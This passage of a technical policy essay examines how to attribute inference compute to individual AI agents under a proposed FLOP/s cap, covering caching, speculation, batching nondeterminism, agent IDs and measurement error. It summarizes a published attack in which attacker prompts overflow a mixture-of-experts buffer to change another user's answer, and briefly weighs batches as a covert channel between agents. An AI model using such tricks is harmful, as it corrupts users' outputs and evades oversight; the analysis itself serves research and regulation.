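operations = b × F + A × (b × s + b(b + 1)/2)

F is the number of operations per token that use the weights, and A is the number of attention operations for each earlier token. The formula applies to conventional attention, and it predicted the relative speeds measured on a small model to within 4%. In 665,186 requests from the coding agents Claude and Codex, the median input was about 132,000 tokens. Suppose a server deletes 40,000 tokens of a context that long. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, F is 0.2 trillion and A is about 3 million,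 so recomputing the last 40,000 tokens takes about 2.1 × 10^16 FLOP, while recomputing 40,000 tokens near the beginning takes only 1.1 × 10^16. Common engines delete from the end because other requests are more likely to share the beginning.

Repeated evictions can waste far more. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, replayed 399 olympiad-level math problems whose median answer was 17,089 tokens. Under each of three existing systems, 21% to 23% of requests stalled for more than a minute, and about one in six for more than five minutes. In a separate test with reduced memory, one request paused for 21.5 seconds, produced 28 tokens, then paused for another 26.3 seconds. If a server had to rebuild 17,000 tokens of context to produce 28 new ones, it would process about 600 tokens per token delivered.

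These figures come from workloads chosen to fill the chips' memory, so they don't show how often evictions happen in ordinary service. They also measure waiting time rather than computation. Two of the three systems can copy caches to ordinary memory and load them back, which takes time but almost no floating-point operations. Shi and colleagues' own system copies a cache when there is room and recomputes it when there isn't, so whether an eviction adds to a request's operation count can depend on how full the server's memory was at the time. The engine tracks which request it evicted, so it can log any repeated tokens under that request's ID.

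### Retries and answers nobody sees

Programs that use a model often check its answers and ask again when one fails. In Sah's test, 11 of 120 requests that required reasoning ended without the expected answer, five of them because they reached the length limit. An application that checked the results would have sent those 11 requests again. The server treats a retry as a new request, so the provider can count its operations exactly but may not be able to link it to the original task unless the application sends an ID.

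A provider can also generate several answers, score them and show only the best. For eight answers to request A, it could process the prompt once and share the KV cache, using 200 trillion FLOP for the prompt and about 800 trillion for the answers. That is 3.3 times the compute for a single answer, excluding the scoring model. A meter that counted only the prompt and the displayed answer would miss 70% of the total. When Elsworth and colleagues measured energy per prompt for Google's Gemini app, they included the supporting models that score, rank, classify and route prompts. An operation count would also need to include these models, with a common ID for every call that one prompt triggers.

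### Does discarded work belong under a cap?

Aguirre's compute causal graph, which contains every computation that could have changed the output, answers part of this question. If the third of four guesses fails in a round, the graph includes the full model's results at the first three positions, because they approved two guesses and supplied the replacement for the third. It excludes the results at the last two positions, because the server would drop them whatever they were. The number of full-model positions in the graph always equals the number of tokens delivered, so counting output tokens correctly counts the positions that could have affected the answer, though it omits the chips' work on discarded positions. The draft model's work stays in the graph because different guesses could have led to different text, although the overall probability of each possible text would be the same.

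There is a good case for leaving rejected guesses out of a cap meant to limit what a system can do, because they make the system no more capable at a given number of output tokens. Counting them would raise the figure for people who write in Romansh, and for anyone whose request arrives when the server is quiet and checks more guesses.

A count of delivered tokens per second already captures the speedup from speculation. That speedup is the main argument for counting rejected guesses, because Aguirre wants to cap the rate. DeepSeek's drafter, for example, made text appear 60% to 85% faster for users of its smaller V4 model than the earlier system did at the same total output. With four guesses and p at 0.7, a server whose steps take no longer than before delivers tokens 2.8 times as fast, so a meter that ignores rejected guesses records 2.8 times the FLOP/s, while one that includes them records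 five times the FLOP/s.

Unshown answers are different, because a losing answer would have been shown if it had been better. Choosing the best of eight answers can make a system more capable, so all eight should count toward the cap, as should retries that a program makes because an answer failed a check. Reasoning tokens that the provider bills but hides should also count, because the visible answer depends on them. Rebuilding a KV cache gives the system nothing new, so a cap could count the cached text once per agent, as it could for shared prefixes. The same applies to an attempt that the server abandoned because a chip failed.

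Any exclusion lets the provider decide how to label each computation. If a provider may subtract discarded work, it has a reason to describe a search through many candidate answers as speculation, and readings from a meter on the chips aren't enough to distinguish the two. Counting every position the full model processes avoids this problem, and with four-token drafts it overstates decode operations by at most a factor of five. A provider that came near the cap because of rejected draft tokens could shorten its drafts, though its output would be slower.

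## Whether one user's computation affects another user's output

A log of processed tokens records the work the chips did for each request. Aguirre's compute causal graph may include more, because it contains every computation that could have changed the output, and Aguirre wants a clear reason for treating any earlier computation as irrelevant. If a stranger's request can change a user's answer, the stranger's computation belongs in that user's graph and raises that user's rate.

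In the mathematics of a language model, one user's request can't affect another user's output, because batching keeps each request's arithmetic separate. But chips only approximate that mathematics, and the approximation varies with the batch, so in practice other requests in the batch can affect a user's output.

### How neighbors change the rounding

A floating-point number has a fixed number of digits, so a chip rounds after almost every addition, and the result depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0 because the rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1.

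The order of the additions depends on the batch because kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip, divide the work according to the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of adding up a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it between two cores to keep both busy, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds each one from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. The two totals can differ in their last digits.

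Batch size depends in turn on what happens to the other requests. In the earlier three-request example, C finishes at step 301, when the model picks a stop token, and A decodes alone from then on. If one calculation for C had come out differently, C might have run for 50 more tokens. A would then have shared steps 302 to 351 with C, and the larger batch might have shifted A's probabilities slightly. If two candidates for A's next token were nearly tied, that shift could have changed which one the model picked, and so changed the rest of the answer. The work on C could therefore have changed A's output, even though A's calculations used none of C's numbers.

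In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect on Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and the other 8 said New York City. When the company switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

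In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 conversation prompts through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again at six requests per second. Answers from the second run typically matched the first for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512, but after the first mismatch another usually followed almost immediately. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that such differences are especially pronounced in reasoning models, and that the number and generation of chips can also change answers.

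Neighbors can also change how much computation a request uses. In Luo and colleagues' JouleShare tests, the software always picked the most probable token, but when a request's neighbors changed, its answer stayed the same length in only 33% of cases. In the rest, the length varied by a median of 36 tokens and by up to 305. Serving the same group of requests again gave identical text 97.8% of the time, so chance explains little of this variation. On the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, 305 extra tokens would take about 61 trillion FLOP, a fifth of A's total.

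### Crowded experts

Rounding lets neighbors affect an answer only through the size and shape of the batch. In some mixture-of-experts models, the content of their requests matters too. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), which applied the design to images, gave each expert a buffer that held a fixed number of tokens:

buffer size = C × (tokens in the batch) × (experts per token) ÷ (number of experts)

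C is a margin for uneven demand. If the router sends an expert more tokens than its buffer holds, the expert skips the extra ones, which pass to the next layer without its contribution.

In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) demonstrated an attack that changes one user's output through other prompts in the same batch. They used Mixtral 8x7B, which sends each token to two of eight experts, and limited each expert to 38 of the 96 tokens in a batch. The batch held eight 12-token prompts. The last asked the model to solve 1+1, and the attacker controlled the other seven. The attacker changed random tokens in those seven and kept the changes that made the right answer less likely. After about 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert's buffer, leaving no room for the victim's token, and the model's most probable answer eventually changed from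 2 to 1.

The attack failed when each buffer could hold at least half the batch or when the victim's prompt came first in it. It also failed on Mixtral as released, which doesn't limit buffer capacity.

Current open models don't seem to displace tokens when they serve users. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss-120b and several other mixture-of-experts models as giving the same results in any batch once the engine fixes the order of additions. Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts through each of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3, first one at a time and then together, and the tokens and their probabilities matched exactly. Displacement would have caused a mismatch, but the answers were at most eight tokens long, so the test could have missed a limit that rarely takes effect. Outsiders can't rule out displacement in closed models.

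### What the strict reading implies

Read literally, the causal test merges all the requests in a batch into one system. Under continuous batching, the batch on a busy server never empties, so the system keeps growing. Request C overlaps with A, a later request overlaps with C, and each can affect the next. Requests on different machines also affect each other if a router sends new work to the less busy machine, as in Luo and colleagues' test with two groups of chips. Over time, the graph of a single answer would grow to include most of the cluster's computation.

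If other users' computation counts toward each user's rate, that rate would be the speed of the whole cluster. Aguirre's cluster-speed approximation, which looked 2,000 times too high for users of a shared service, would then be roughly right under his own definition.

A cap on this basis would no longer reflect anything about individual systems. A service with more than about 100,000 H100s behind one router would exceed 10^20 FLOP/s for every customer, including someone who asked for a recipe. If the company split the chips evenly between two routers, every customer's rate would halve, although no agent would run slower. An agent with 1,000 chips to itself would have the same rate as a chat user who shares 1,000 chips with thousands of others.

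### Making results independent of the batch

Providers could instead remove the influence by using batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in one fixed order whatever else is in the batch. In 2026, two widely used open-source engines offer these kernels, vLLM as an optional beta setting and SGLang as a deterministic mode. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both by running the same prompts alone and in batches of different sizes, and counting how often the model's raw scores for the next token matched to the last bit.

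| Engine and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, matches out of 296 | Gemma 3 4B, matches out of 296 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so a provider can't assume that switching the mode on is enough. Qin and colleagues built Vosti, an engine with a computer-checked proof that, for a fixed model and hardware setup, a request's results depend only on its own tokens. The proof assumes that the compiler works correctly. Such a proof would be the kind of clear reason that Aguirre's definition requires.

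The main drawback of batch-invariant inference is that it is slower. In Thinking Machines' test, a server with one chip took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with vLLM's default settings and 42 seconds with the company's best batch-invariant version. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. When only one of 11 requests asked for deterministic results, output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% for large models with vLLM's deterministic mode.

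The overhead of batch-invariant computation may depend largely on engineering effort. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels that DeepSeek wrote for both training and inference. DeepSeek calls the overhead for attention during decode negligible and reports that its batch-invariant matrix multiplication matches or beats the standard method in most major cases.

Some of the faster alternatives make attribution harder. CoRun, built by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt alone and pads every decode step to 256 rows. It ran 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But when only one request is active, 255 rows are padding, and a standard would need a rule for attributing their operations.

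LLM-42 generates an answer normally, replays it in blocks of fixed size, and recomputes whatever doesn't match. Even when every request needed deterministic results, it recomputed at most 11% of tokens. But the replay also runs the output tokens through the full model again, which roughly doubles the request's decode operations. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces this extra computation by replaying only where the top candidates for the next token had close scores.

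Even perfect batch invariance wouldn't satisfy the strict test for every agent. Other users' requests would still affect how long an answer takes, and an agent with a deadline might skip a check because the server was busy. Output could also depend on other users if a router chose between types of chip according to load, since the type of chip affects rounding.

### Ignoring influence that carries no usable information

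A standard could instead leave out any computation that affects an output only through batch size, the order of additions or timing. It could test for this by replacing every neighboring request with an unrelated one that has the same prompt and answer lengths and runs in the same steps. If the output stays identical to the last bit, the neighbors affected it only through those factors.

Ordinary batching should pass this test, since the order in which a kernel adds numbers depends on the shape of the batch and not on the numbers themselves. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction in their proof, where other requests can affect the shape of a computation but can't take part in it. Helper agents fail the test, as they should, because an agent that received unrelated text from its helpers would give a different answer. Displacement in mixture-of-experts models also fails, because the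 content of neighboring requests determines which experts are full. To pass, a provider that limits expert capacity would have to lift the limit or set it high enough that it never takes effect.

Rounding can change results a great deal, but nobody can direct a neighbor's computation toward a better score. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on hosted models in which repeated runs with supposedly deterministic settings produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task scores. An agent could run the same task many times and keep the best result, but those runs would be its own and would already count toward its cap.

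The batch would be nearly useless as a hidden channel between two agents. One agent could vary the length of its requests to affect the other's rounding, but hundreds of other requests change the batch at the same time, and a change in rounding seldom changes a token.

The substitution rule preserves the purpose of Aguirre's definition better than mandatory batch invariance does. Aguirre wants to limit computation because more of it makes a system more capable, and other users' computation in the same batch does not make an agent more capable. Requiring batch invariance would slow down every customer's answers, at least with today's common engines, without making any agent less capable.

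Batch-invariant kernels would still be useful for testing a sample of requests. If answers vary with the other requests in the batch even with the order of additions fixed, something other than rounding connects the requests, and the provider would have to find it before leaving those other requests out of the count.

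## Adding requests up into sessions and agents

To count an agent's compute, a provider has to leave out unrelated requests and find every request the agent made. One task can take many requests. *Talaria* (2026), which describes a serving system for agents, counted 7,386 model requests in 445 runs of software repair tasks, with a median of 11 per run and a maximum of 187. Once the provider has a complete list of an agent's requests, it only has to add up their operations. Compiling the list is harder, because most serving software treats each request as unrelated to the others.

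### How software links requests today

Model providers' APIs normally keep no memory between calls, so an agent sends its whole history with every request. It also sends an API key for an account that may belong to one person or a whole organization. Many companies route their developers' requests through a gateway, a server that forwards them under its own credential, and Anthropic then bills the credential's owner. An API key therefore identifies the account to bill, but not the agent that made the request.

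Agent software can add its own identifiers. Claude Code attaches a session ID to its requests. If it starts a helper agent, the helper's requests also carry an agent ID, and if another helper started it, they carry the parent's ID too. A random prompt ID groups all the requests that serve one instruction from the user, including requests from helpers. Anthropic receives the prompt ID by default only when Claude Code connects to it directly, and a gateway need not forward the session and agent IDs. Other coding agents use different names for similar labels. In a forum post, *Grouping requests into conversations using an API gateway*, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked its makers to add such labels.

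Software systems also define a session differently. Nvidia's *Session IDs* covers Dynamo, a system that spreads requests over many servers, and recommends one ID for each chain of reasoning and tool use. When Dynamo receives requests from Claude Code, it gives each helper its own session ID and records the parent's. A lead agent with 50 helpers is thus one session in Claude Code and 51 in Dynamo, so the same per-session cap would allow 51 times as much in Dynamo. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "request" for a user's instruction and "step" for a single model call with its tool calls. A law would therefore need its own definitions of these terms.

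W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) is a general standard for following a task across several web programs. A program that receives no trace ID creates one, and every later program passes it on, along with an ID for its own operation. This could connect an agent to its helpers and tools, but the standard was designed for finding faults. A program may restart the trace when a request crosses into another organization, and a hostile caller can forge IDs. Many services also record only a sample of requests, and recording one task in 100 is enough to find a slow server but not to add up an agent's compute.

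OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is standardizing the records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent ID, a conversation ID and token counts, including a separate count for cached tokens. The conventions are still in development and require the conversation ID only when it is available. The provider's name may also be wrong, because many companies copy OpenAI's interface and a monitoring tool can't always tell them apart.

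Some serving systems now track whole agents, often to decide whether to keep an agent's KV cache while it waits for a tool. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) argues that the unit of scheduling should sometimes be the session or agent program instead of the request. *AgentServeSim* (2026), a simulator for such systems, keeps one record per program through all its calls and tool waits. A provider could add a running FLOP total to such a record. *KAIROS* (2026) identifies each agent without changing its code, by using a small program that launches the agent, assigns it an ID and hides the ID in the API key. For a commercial service, this would work only if customers agreed to launch their agents that way.

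A provider can also rebuild sessions from its own logs. Wang, Lin and colleagues did this in *SMetric* (2026) for two clusters, each with thousands of chips or more, that served a commercial coding agent. They linked two requests if both came from the same account, the second was one turn later, and its prompt began with the first request's entire prompt. Matching needed only hashes of the prompts, so the researchers never saw the text. The most active quarter of the sessions accounted for more than 80% of the tokens.

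The rebuilt sessions averaged 2.3 turns, compared with 33 in a public record of OpenAI's Codex agent. Some of that gap could be an artifact, since a two-hour log cuts long sessions short and every missed link splits a session in two. The method also identifies sessions rather than agents. A helper that starts from a fresh prompt matches no earlier request, and Wang, Lin and colleagues treat helpers that copy their parent's context as separate sessions.

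### Proposed IDs for agents

Several researchers want agents to carry IDs that outsiders can check. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session, with links between an instance and any others it creates. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give even a helper that runs for seconds its own ID, with a verifiable link to its parent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the process IDs that an operating system uses to monitor programs and restrict their resources. Enforcing a compute cap on agents would require something similar.

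These proposals mainly guard against impersonation. A company could sign an ID so that others can verify who issued it, and bind it to an agent's outputs so that nobody else can reuse it. But an operator trying to stay under a cap gains by leaving the ID off some requests or giving one agent many IDs, and a signature prevents neither. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favors IDs that anyone can generate cryptographically without a central authority. This ensures that no two agents share an ID, but one agent can still have several.

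A provider could give operators a reason to label their requests by treating all unlabeled requests from one account as a single system. However, a company whose chatbot serves thousands of people would look like one enormous agent until it labeled its requests.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The provider | Which account pays |
| Response ID | The provider | Which request an output came from |
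| Session, agent and parent IDs | The agent's software | Only that the sender labeled its requests this way |
| Trace ID | The first program that supports tracing | Only that the sender had the ID, which anyone can copy |
| Rebuilt session | The provider, from its logs | That one prompt continues another from the same account |
| Signed agent ID (proposed) | Usually the company running the agent | That this company issued the ID |

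### Where the links break

When an agent uses models from several providers, each provider can count its own share of the usage exactly, but none has the total. This can happen without the agent's developer choosing it, because LLM Gateway, a service that forwards requests to many providers, normally chooses a provider for each request separately. Adding up the shares requires a common ID and each provider's own FLOP figures, since a token takes different amounts of computation on different models.

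Tools can call models too. *Astraea* (2025), a scheduling system for agents, distinguishes calls to tools that contain no model from calls in which one model directs others. The difference may not be visible to the agent. If a search tool uses a model to summarize web pages, the request goes out under the toolmaker's API key, so to the model provider it looks like a request from another customer. The compute for the summary still belongs in the agent's causal graph, because a different summary could have changed the agent's answer.

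When an agent hands work to an agent under another company's account, matching prompts within one account can't find the connection, and the other company can't interpret the first agent's session ID. Only an ID passed along with the work, such as a trace ID or a signed link to a parent, would connect the two.

Long conversations and long pauses also make it harder to link a session's requests. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces the history with a summary (compaction), so the next prompt no longer begins with the old one. The session ID stays the same, but matching requests by prompt would probably fail. In the *SMetric* logs, about 90% of cache reuse came within roughly 100 seconds, but a few sessions resumed hours later, probably after a user had left the agent waiting. Serving software that discards its records of idle sessions would count the resumed work as a new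 session.

Aguirre ends the causal graph where a human significantly changes the input, so it is sometimes correct to start a new count at a new instruction. Of the identifiers in use, Claude Code's prompt ID is closest to the unit this definition describes, because it changes with each user instruction and covers the helpers that instruction started. A session ID would combine work that Aguirre's definition separates.

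None of these failures changes a provider's total, because the provider still logs every operation. A missing link lowers the figure for one agent and leaves the rest of its work under other names. A shared credential can raise the figure if a regulator treats all the work under it as one system's. The legal question of what counts as one AI is separate, though *How to Count AIs* notes that a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models.

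### Choosing the time window

Even when every request has been linked to the right agent, the agent's FLOP/s depends on the interval chosen for the calculation. Suppose an agent makes one call a minute to a model with 100 billion active parameters. In each call, the model processes 10,000 tokens of new tool results in one second and writes 1,000 tokens in ten seconds. The agent then waits for the next tool. After ten calls, it stops for the rest of the hour until its user replies. Counting only operations that use the weights, at 0.2 trillion per token, each call takes about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP.

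| Window | Rate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| The busiest second | 2 × 10^15 |
| A second of writing | 2 × 10^13 |
| A working minute | 3.7 × 10^13 |
| The whole hour | 6.1 × 10^12 |

The rate in the busiest second is about 330 times the hourly average. A one-second window mostly measures how quickly the server reads prompts, while an hour-long window hides ten minutes of continuous work. A window of about a minute seems better, although any single length favors some pattern of use.

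The window should also slide. If a regulator checks each clock hour separately, an agent can use a full hour's allowance between 9:30 and 10:00 and another between 10:00 and 10:30. It would then run at twice the permitted average for an hour without breaking the rule.

Requests that run past the end of a time window also need a rule. When Luo and colleagues attribute the energy of a continuously running service, they assign such a request's later work to the window in which it arrived. This works for billing but not for measuring a rate. A request that decodes 100 tokens per second for two minutes performs 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP, and with one-second windows the rule would assign it all to the first second, 120 times the true rate. Their online ledger also allocates energy every second, but it divides each step's energy among the windows the step overlaps. A FLOP/s meter should divide compute the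 same way.

### Dividing by the interval between outputs

Aguirre avoids choosing a time window by dividing the compute used to produce the next output by the time since the previous one. That works for an agent that produces one output after another, but not for one whose parts produce outputs at different times.

Suppose 50 helpers each spend two minutes writing a 12,000-token report, and the reports arrive one second apart. Each report takes 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP. Dividing that by the one-second gap between arrivals gives 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, although all 50 helpers together never exceed 10^15 FLOP/s. If the reports arrive a hundredth of a second apart, the result is 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If two arrive at the same instant, the calculation divides by zero.

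Aguirre also describes the rate as the change in Output Compute from one output to the next. That rate is about zero here, because the reports don't build on each other and each took the same amount of work.

Summing the operations of all linked requests within a fixed length of time gives a rate that doesn't depend on when anyone receives an answer. If a regulator instead counted only the lead agent's final answers as outputs, the rate would be an average over the time between answers, and the operator could lower it by delaying them. For example, holding back an answer for ten extra minutes after ten minutes of work would halve the rate, even though the chips did the same work.

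### Fifty-one agents

The following example compares the effects of windows and lost links. A lead agent starts 50 others, and all 51 decode at 100 tokens per second during the same two minutes of every ten. On the 100-billion-parameter model, each agent uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s while decoding. The table again leaves out attention and prompt processing.

| What the provider can link | Peak rate (FLOP/s) | Ten-minute average (FLOP/s) |
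|---|---|---|
| All 51 agents | 1.02 × 10^15 | 2.04 × 10^14 |
| The lead and 25 helpers | 5.2 × 10^14 | 1.04 × 10^14 |
| The lead only | 2 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^12 |

Losing the links to half the helpers roughly halves both figures. Using the average instead of the peak divides the result by five, so the choice of window matters more here than the missing links. The operator can also lower the peak without changing the work. If the agents took turns, with only ten or eleven writing at any moment, the peak would fall to about 2 × 10^14, close to the average.

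Reading prompts can produce a higher peak compute rate than writing output. If each agent begins its two minutes by processing 10,000 new tokens, and the servers finish all 51 prompts in ten seconds, they run at about 10^16 FLOP/s during those seconds. That is ten times the peak from writing, but the ten-minute average rises only to 3.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The higher peak is still a hundredth of Aguirre's reporting threshold. How much a lost link matters for compliance depends on how close a system is to the limit.

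### Charging by request or by user

Operations add up the same way however a provider groups them, but the division of shared energy can change with the grouping. Luo and colleagues point out that the Shapley value, which they use to divide the energy of reading the weights, depends on whether the participants are requests or users. If they are requests, a user with n of the m requests in a step is assigned n/m of that energy. If they are users, everyone in the step is assigned an equal share.

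Suppose a step holds one request from each of the 51 agents, which all belong to one customer, and one request from each of 49 other users. Dividing the step's shared energy equally among requests assigns 51% of it to the customer, while dividing it equally among users assigns the customer 2%. On Qwen2.5-7B, where the shared energy is about 2.7 joules per step, the customer's share is 1.38 joules by request and 0.05 joules by user. Both are correct Shapley values, and the energy that each request adds on its own is the same under both.

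The choice also affects the customer's incentives. If weight reads are charged by user, the customer could start 50 more helpers without raising its share. Spreading the 51 agents over five accounts would raise its share to 9%, so it would have a reason to keep them in one account. If weight reads are charged by request, the number of accounts makes no difference. If they are charged by session, the customer's share is 2% under Claude Code's definition of a session and 51% under Dynamo's.

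The grouping affects operation counts only when a rule assigns each agent all the compute for a shared prefix once. If all 51 agents work from the same 100,000 tokens of code, processing the code takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP. That amount is counted once if the group is treated as one agent, but 51 times, or about 10^18 FLOP, if the agents are counted separately and then added up. Spread over ten minutes, the larger total is 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, eight times what the agents average while writing. A provider should therefore link the helpers to their lead before removing repeated prefixes, or the figure will depend mainly on how many helpers shared the code.

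## How much error a cap could tolerate

Whether a lost link or a caching rule matters depends on how close a system runs to the cap. A tenfold error is harmless for a system at a thousandth of the cap, but a 5% error can change whether a system at 98% is found to exceed it. The tolerable error therefore depends on how much compute real sessions use.

### One session against the cap

On the example model with 100 billion active parameters, a session that generates 100 tokens per second uses about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to 50,000 such sessions running at once, and his cap of 10^20 FLOP/s corresponds to 5 million.

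Commercial services run at similar speeds. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed 97 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5.5, 83 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish how many parameters are active in these models, but the makers of open models usually do, often in the model's name. Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active for each token. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek's largest model. The table multiplies the output speed by two operations per active parameter.

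| Model | Active parameters (billion) | Tokens per second | One session (FLOP/s) | Sessions needed for 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 100 | 100 | 2.0 × 10^13 | 50,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 49 | 78 | 7.7 × 10^12 | 130,000 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B | 95 | 40 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 130,000 |
| K2 Horizon 375B A23B | 23 | 681 | 3.1 × 10^13 | 32,000 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 405 | 40 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 31,000 |

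All four real models are within a factor of three of the example. Long contexts and rejected draft tokens could make the figures several times higher, but one stream of text would still be thousands of times below the reporting threshold. For a single stream to reach 10^18 FLOP/s at the speed of Claude Opus 5.5, the model would need about 5 quadrillion active parameters, roughly 2,000 times Qwen3.8's total.

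Aguirre's own estimate for one session is far higher, at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for generating text at human speed. He bases it on 560 trillion FLOP per GPT-4 token in *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, part of Keep the Future Human. At two operations per active parameter, that would require 280 trillion active parameters. The intended figure was probably 560 billion FLOP, which implies a plausible 280 billion. If so, 10^20 FLOP/s could serve about 25 million people using GPT-4 at reading speed, not 25,000. A legislature that set a cap as a multiple of human speed would need to resolve this 1,000-fold difference first, because it is larger than most attribution errors.

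Reading takes much more compute per second than writing. Many leading models accept prompts of a million tokens, and reading one would take about 13 seconds at the pace Epoch AI measured for Claude Sonnet 5. On the example model, the weights alone need 2 × 10^17 FLOP for such a prompt, or 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s while the server reads. Conventional attention would raise the rate to 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, although newer designs probably need much less. At these rates, only about 8 to 65 sessions reading at once would reach the reporting threshold, and 750 to 6,500 would reach the cap. But the burst is short, so one such prompt averages at most 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s over an hour.

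A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would thus apply to fleets of agents, or to systems that read enormous amounts of text at once. Public data on how many agents one operator runs are scarce, so fleet growth is hard to measure directly. Hardware prices give a lower bound on how fast an operator with a fixed budget could expand. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of the same computing performance fell about 30% a year, so a fixed budget buys about twice as much every two years. At that pace, an operator with 51 agents would need about 20 years to reach 50,000.

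An operator willing to spend more could get there much sooner. At Aguirre's estimate of $5 million for 100 B200 chips, the 400 chips needed to reach 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic would cost about $20 million. Decoding sessions use only part of a chip's arithmetic capacity, so running 50,000 of them would take more than 400 chips, but many companies could still afford it.

### What a meter can decide

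Suppose the cap is C, and the true rate could be up to k times higher or lower than the estimate. If the estimate is below C/k, the system certainly complies. If it is above kC, the system certainly breaks the cap. If it is between C/k and kC, the system may or may not comply.

If the cap is 10^20 FLOP/s and estimates can be off by a factor of 1.3, it is unclear whether a system with an estimate between 7.7 × 10^19 and 1.3 × 10^20 exceeds the cap. A factor of 2 widens that range to between 5 × 10^19 and 2 × 10^20, and a factor of 10 widens it to between 10^19 and 10^21. The range is narrower if the error goes in only one direction. Lost links between agents only lower an estimate, so an estimate above the cap would prove a breach even if the provider had missed half of the agents.

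Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard ways of handling the undecided range. JCGM (2012), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, describes three decision rules. Under one of them, simple acceptance, the inspector compares the measured value directly with the limit, and the two sides share the risk of mistakes. Up to half of these decisions can be wrong when the value is close to the limit, so the guide recommends first checking that the measurement is accurate enough. For example, inspectors who verify measuring instruments may require an uncertainty of no more than a third of the error the instrument is allowed.

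The other two rules use a guard band, a gap between the legal limit and the value at which the inspector acts. In guarded acceptance, the inspector certifies only measured values well below the limit. A gap of twice the standard uncertainty, a common choice, keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a violator at or below 2.3%. In guarded rejection, the inspector penalizes only measured values well above the limit. The JCGM gives the example of a 100 km/h speed limit and a radar gun with a standard uncertainty of 2%. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding would ticket only drivers measured at 107 km/h or more.

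Which rule to use depends on which mistake is worse. Aguirre wants personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence, and a court would want clear evidence of a breach before imposing it. A regulator trying to prevent a dangerous system from running would accept stopping some legal ones. The two aims are compatible if a figure in the undecided range triggers a closer inspection. The JCGM describes a similar procedure for nandrolone, a banned growth hormone that also occurs naturally in some farm animals. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per liter, a screening result of 2.37 or more makes a sample suspect, and a second test then confirms or clears it.

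Aguirre's safe harbor, an exemption from strict liability, already works like a wide guard band, because the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* set its threshold at least ten times lower than the cap. A developer who truthfully estimates 10^19 FLOP/s could be off by a factor of ten without the system exceeding the cap. Systems between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s are legal but can't use this safe harbor, however accurately their developers measure them.

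Guard bands can't solve the whole problem, because the JCGM assumes that the measured quantity has essentially one true value, as a car's speed does at a given moment. An agent that reuses a cached document has several compute rates, depending on who is assigned the compute used to process the document, and better instruments won't show which is right. The guide also assumes that the inspector has already corrected for all known systematic errors. A law therefore has to specify its conventions before anyone can calculate a guard band.

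### The European precedent

The European Commission has already dealt with some of these questions for training. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025, explain how companies should estimate training compute for the AI Act's thresholds. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

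A company may use any method as long as it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It has to document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The annex describes two common methods, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. The hardware method uses this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

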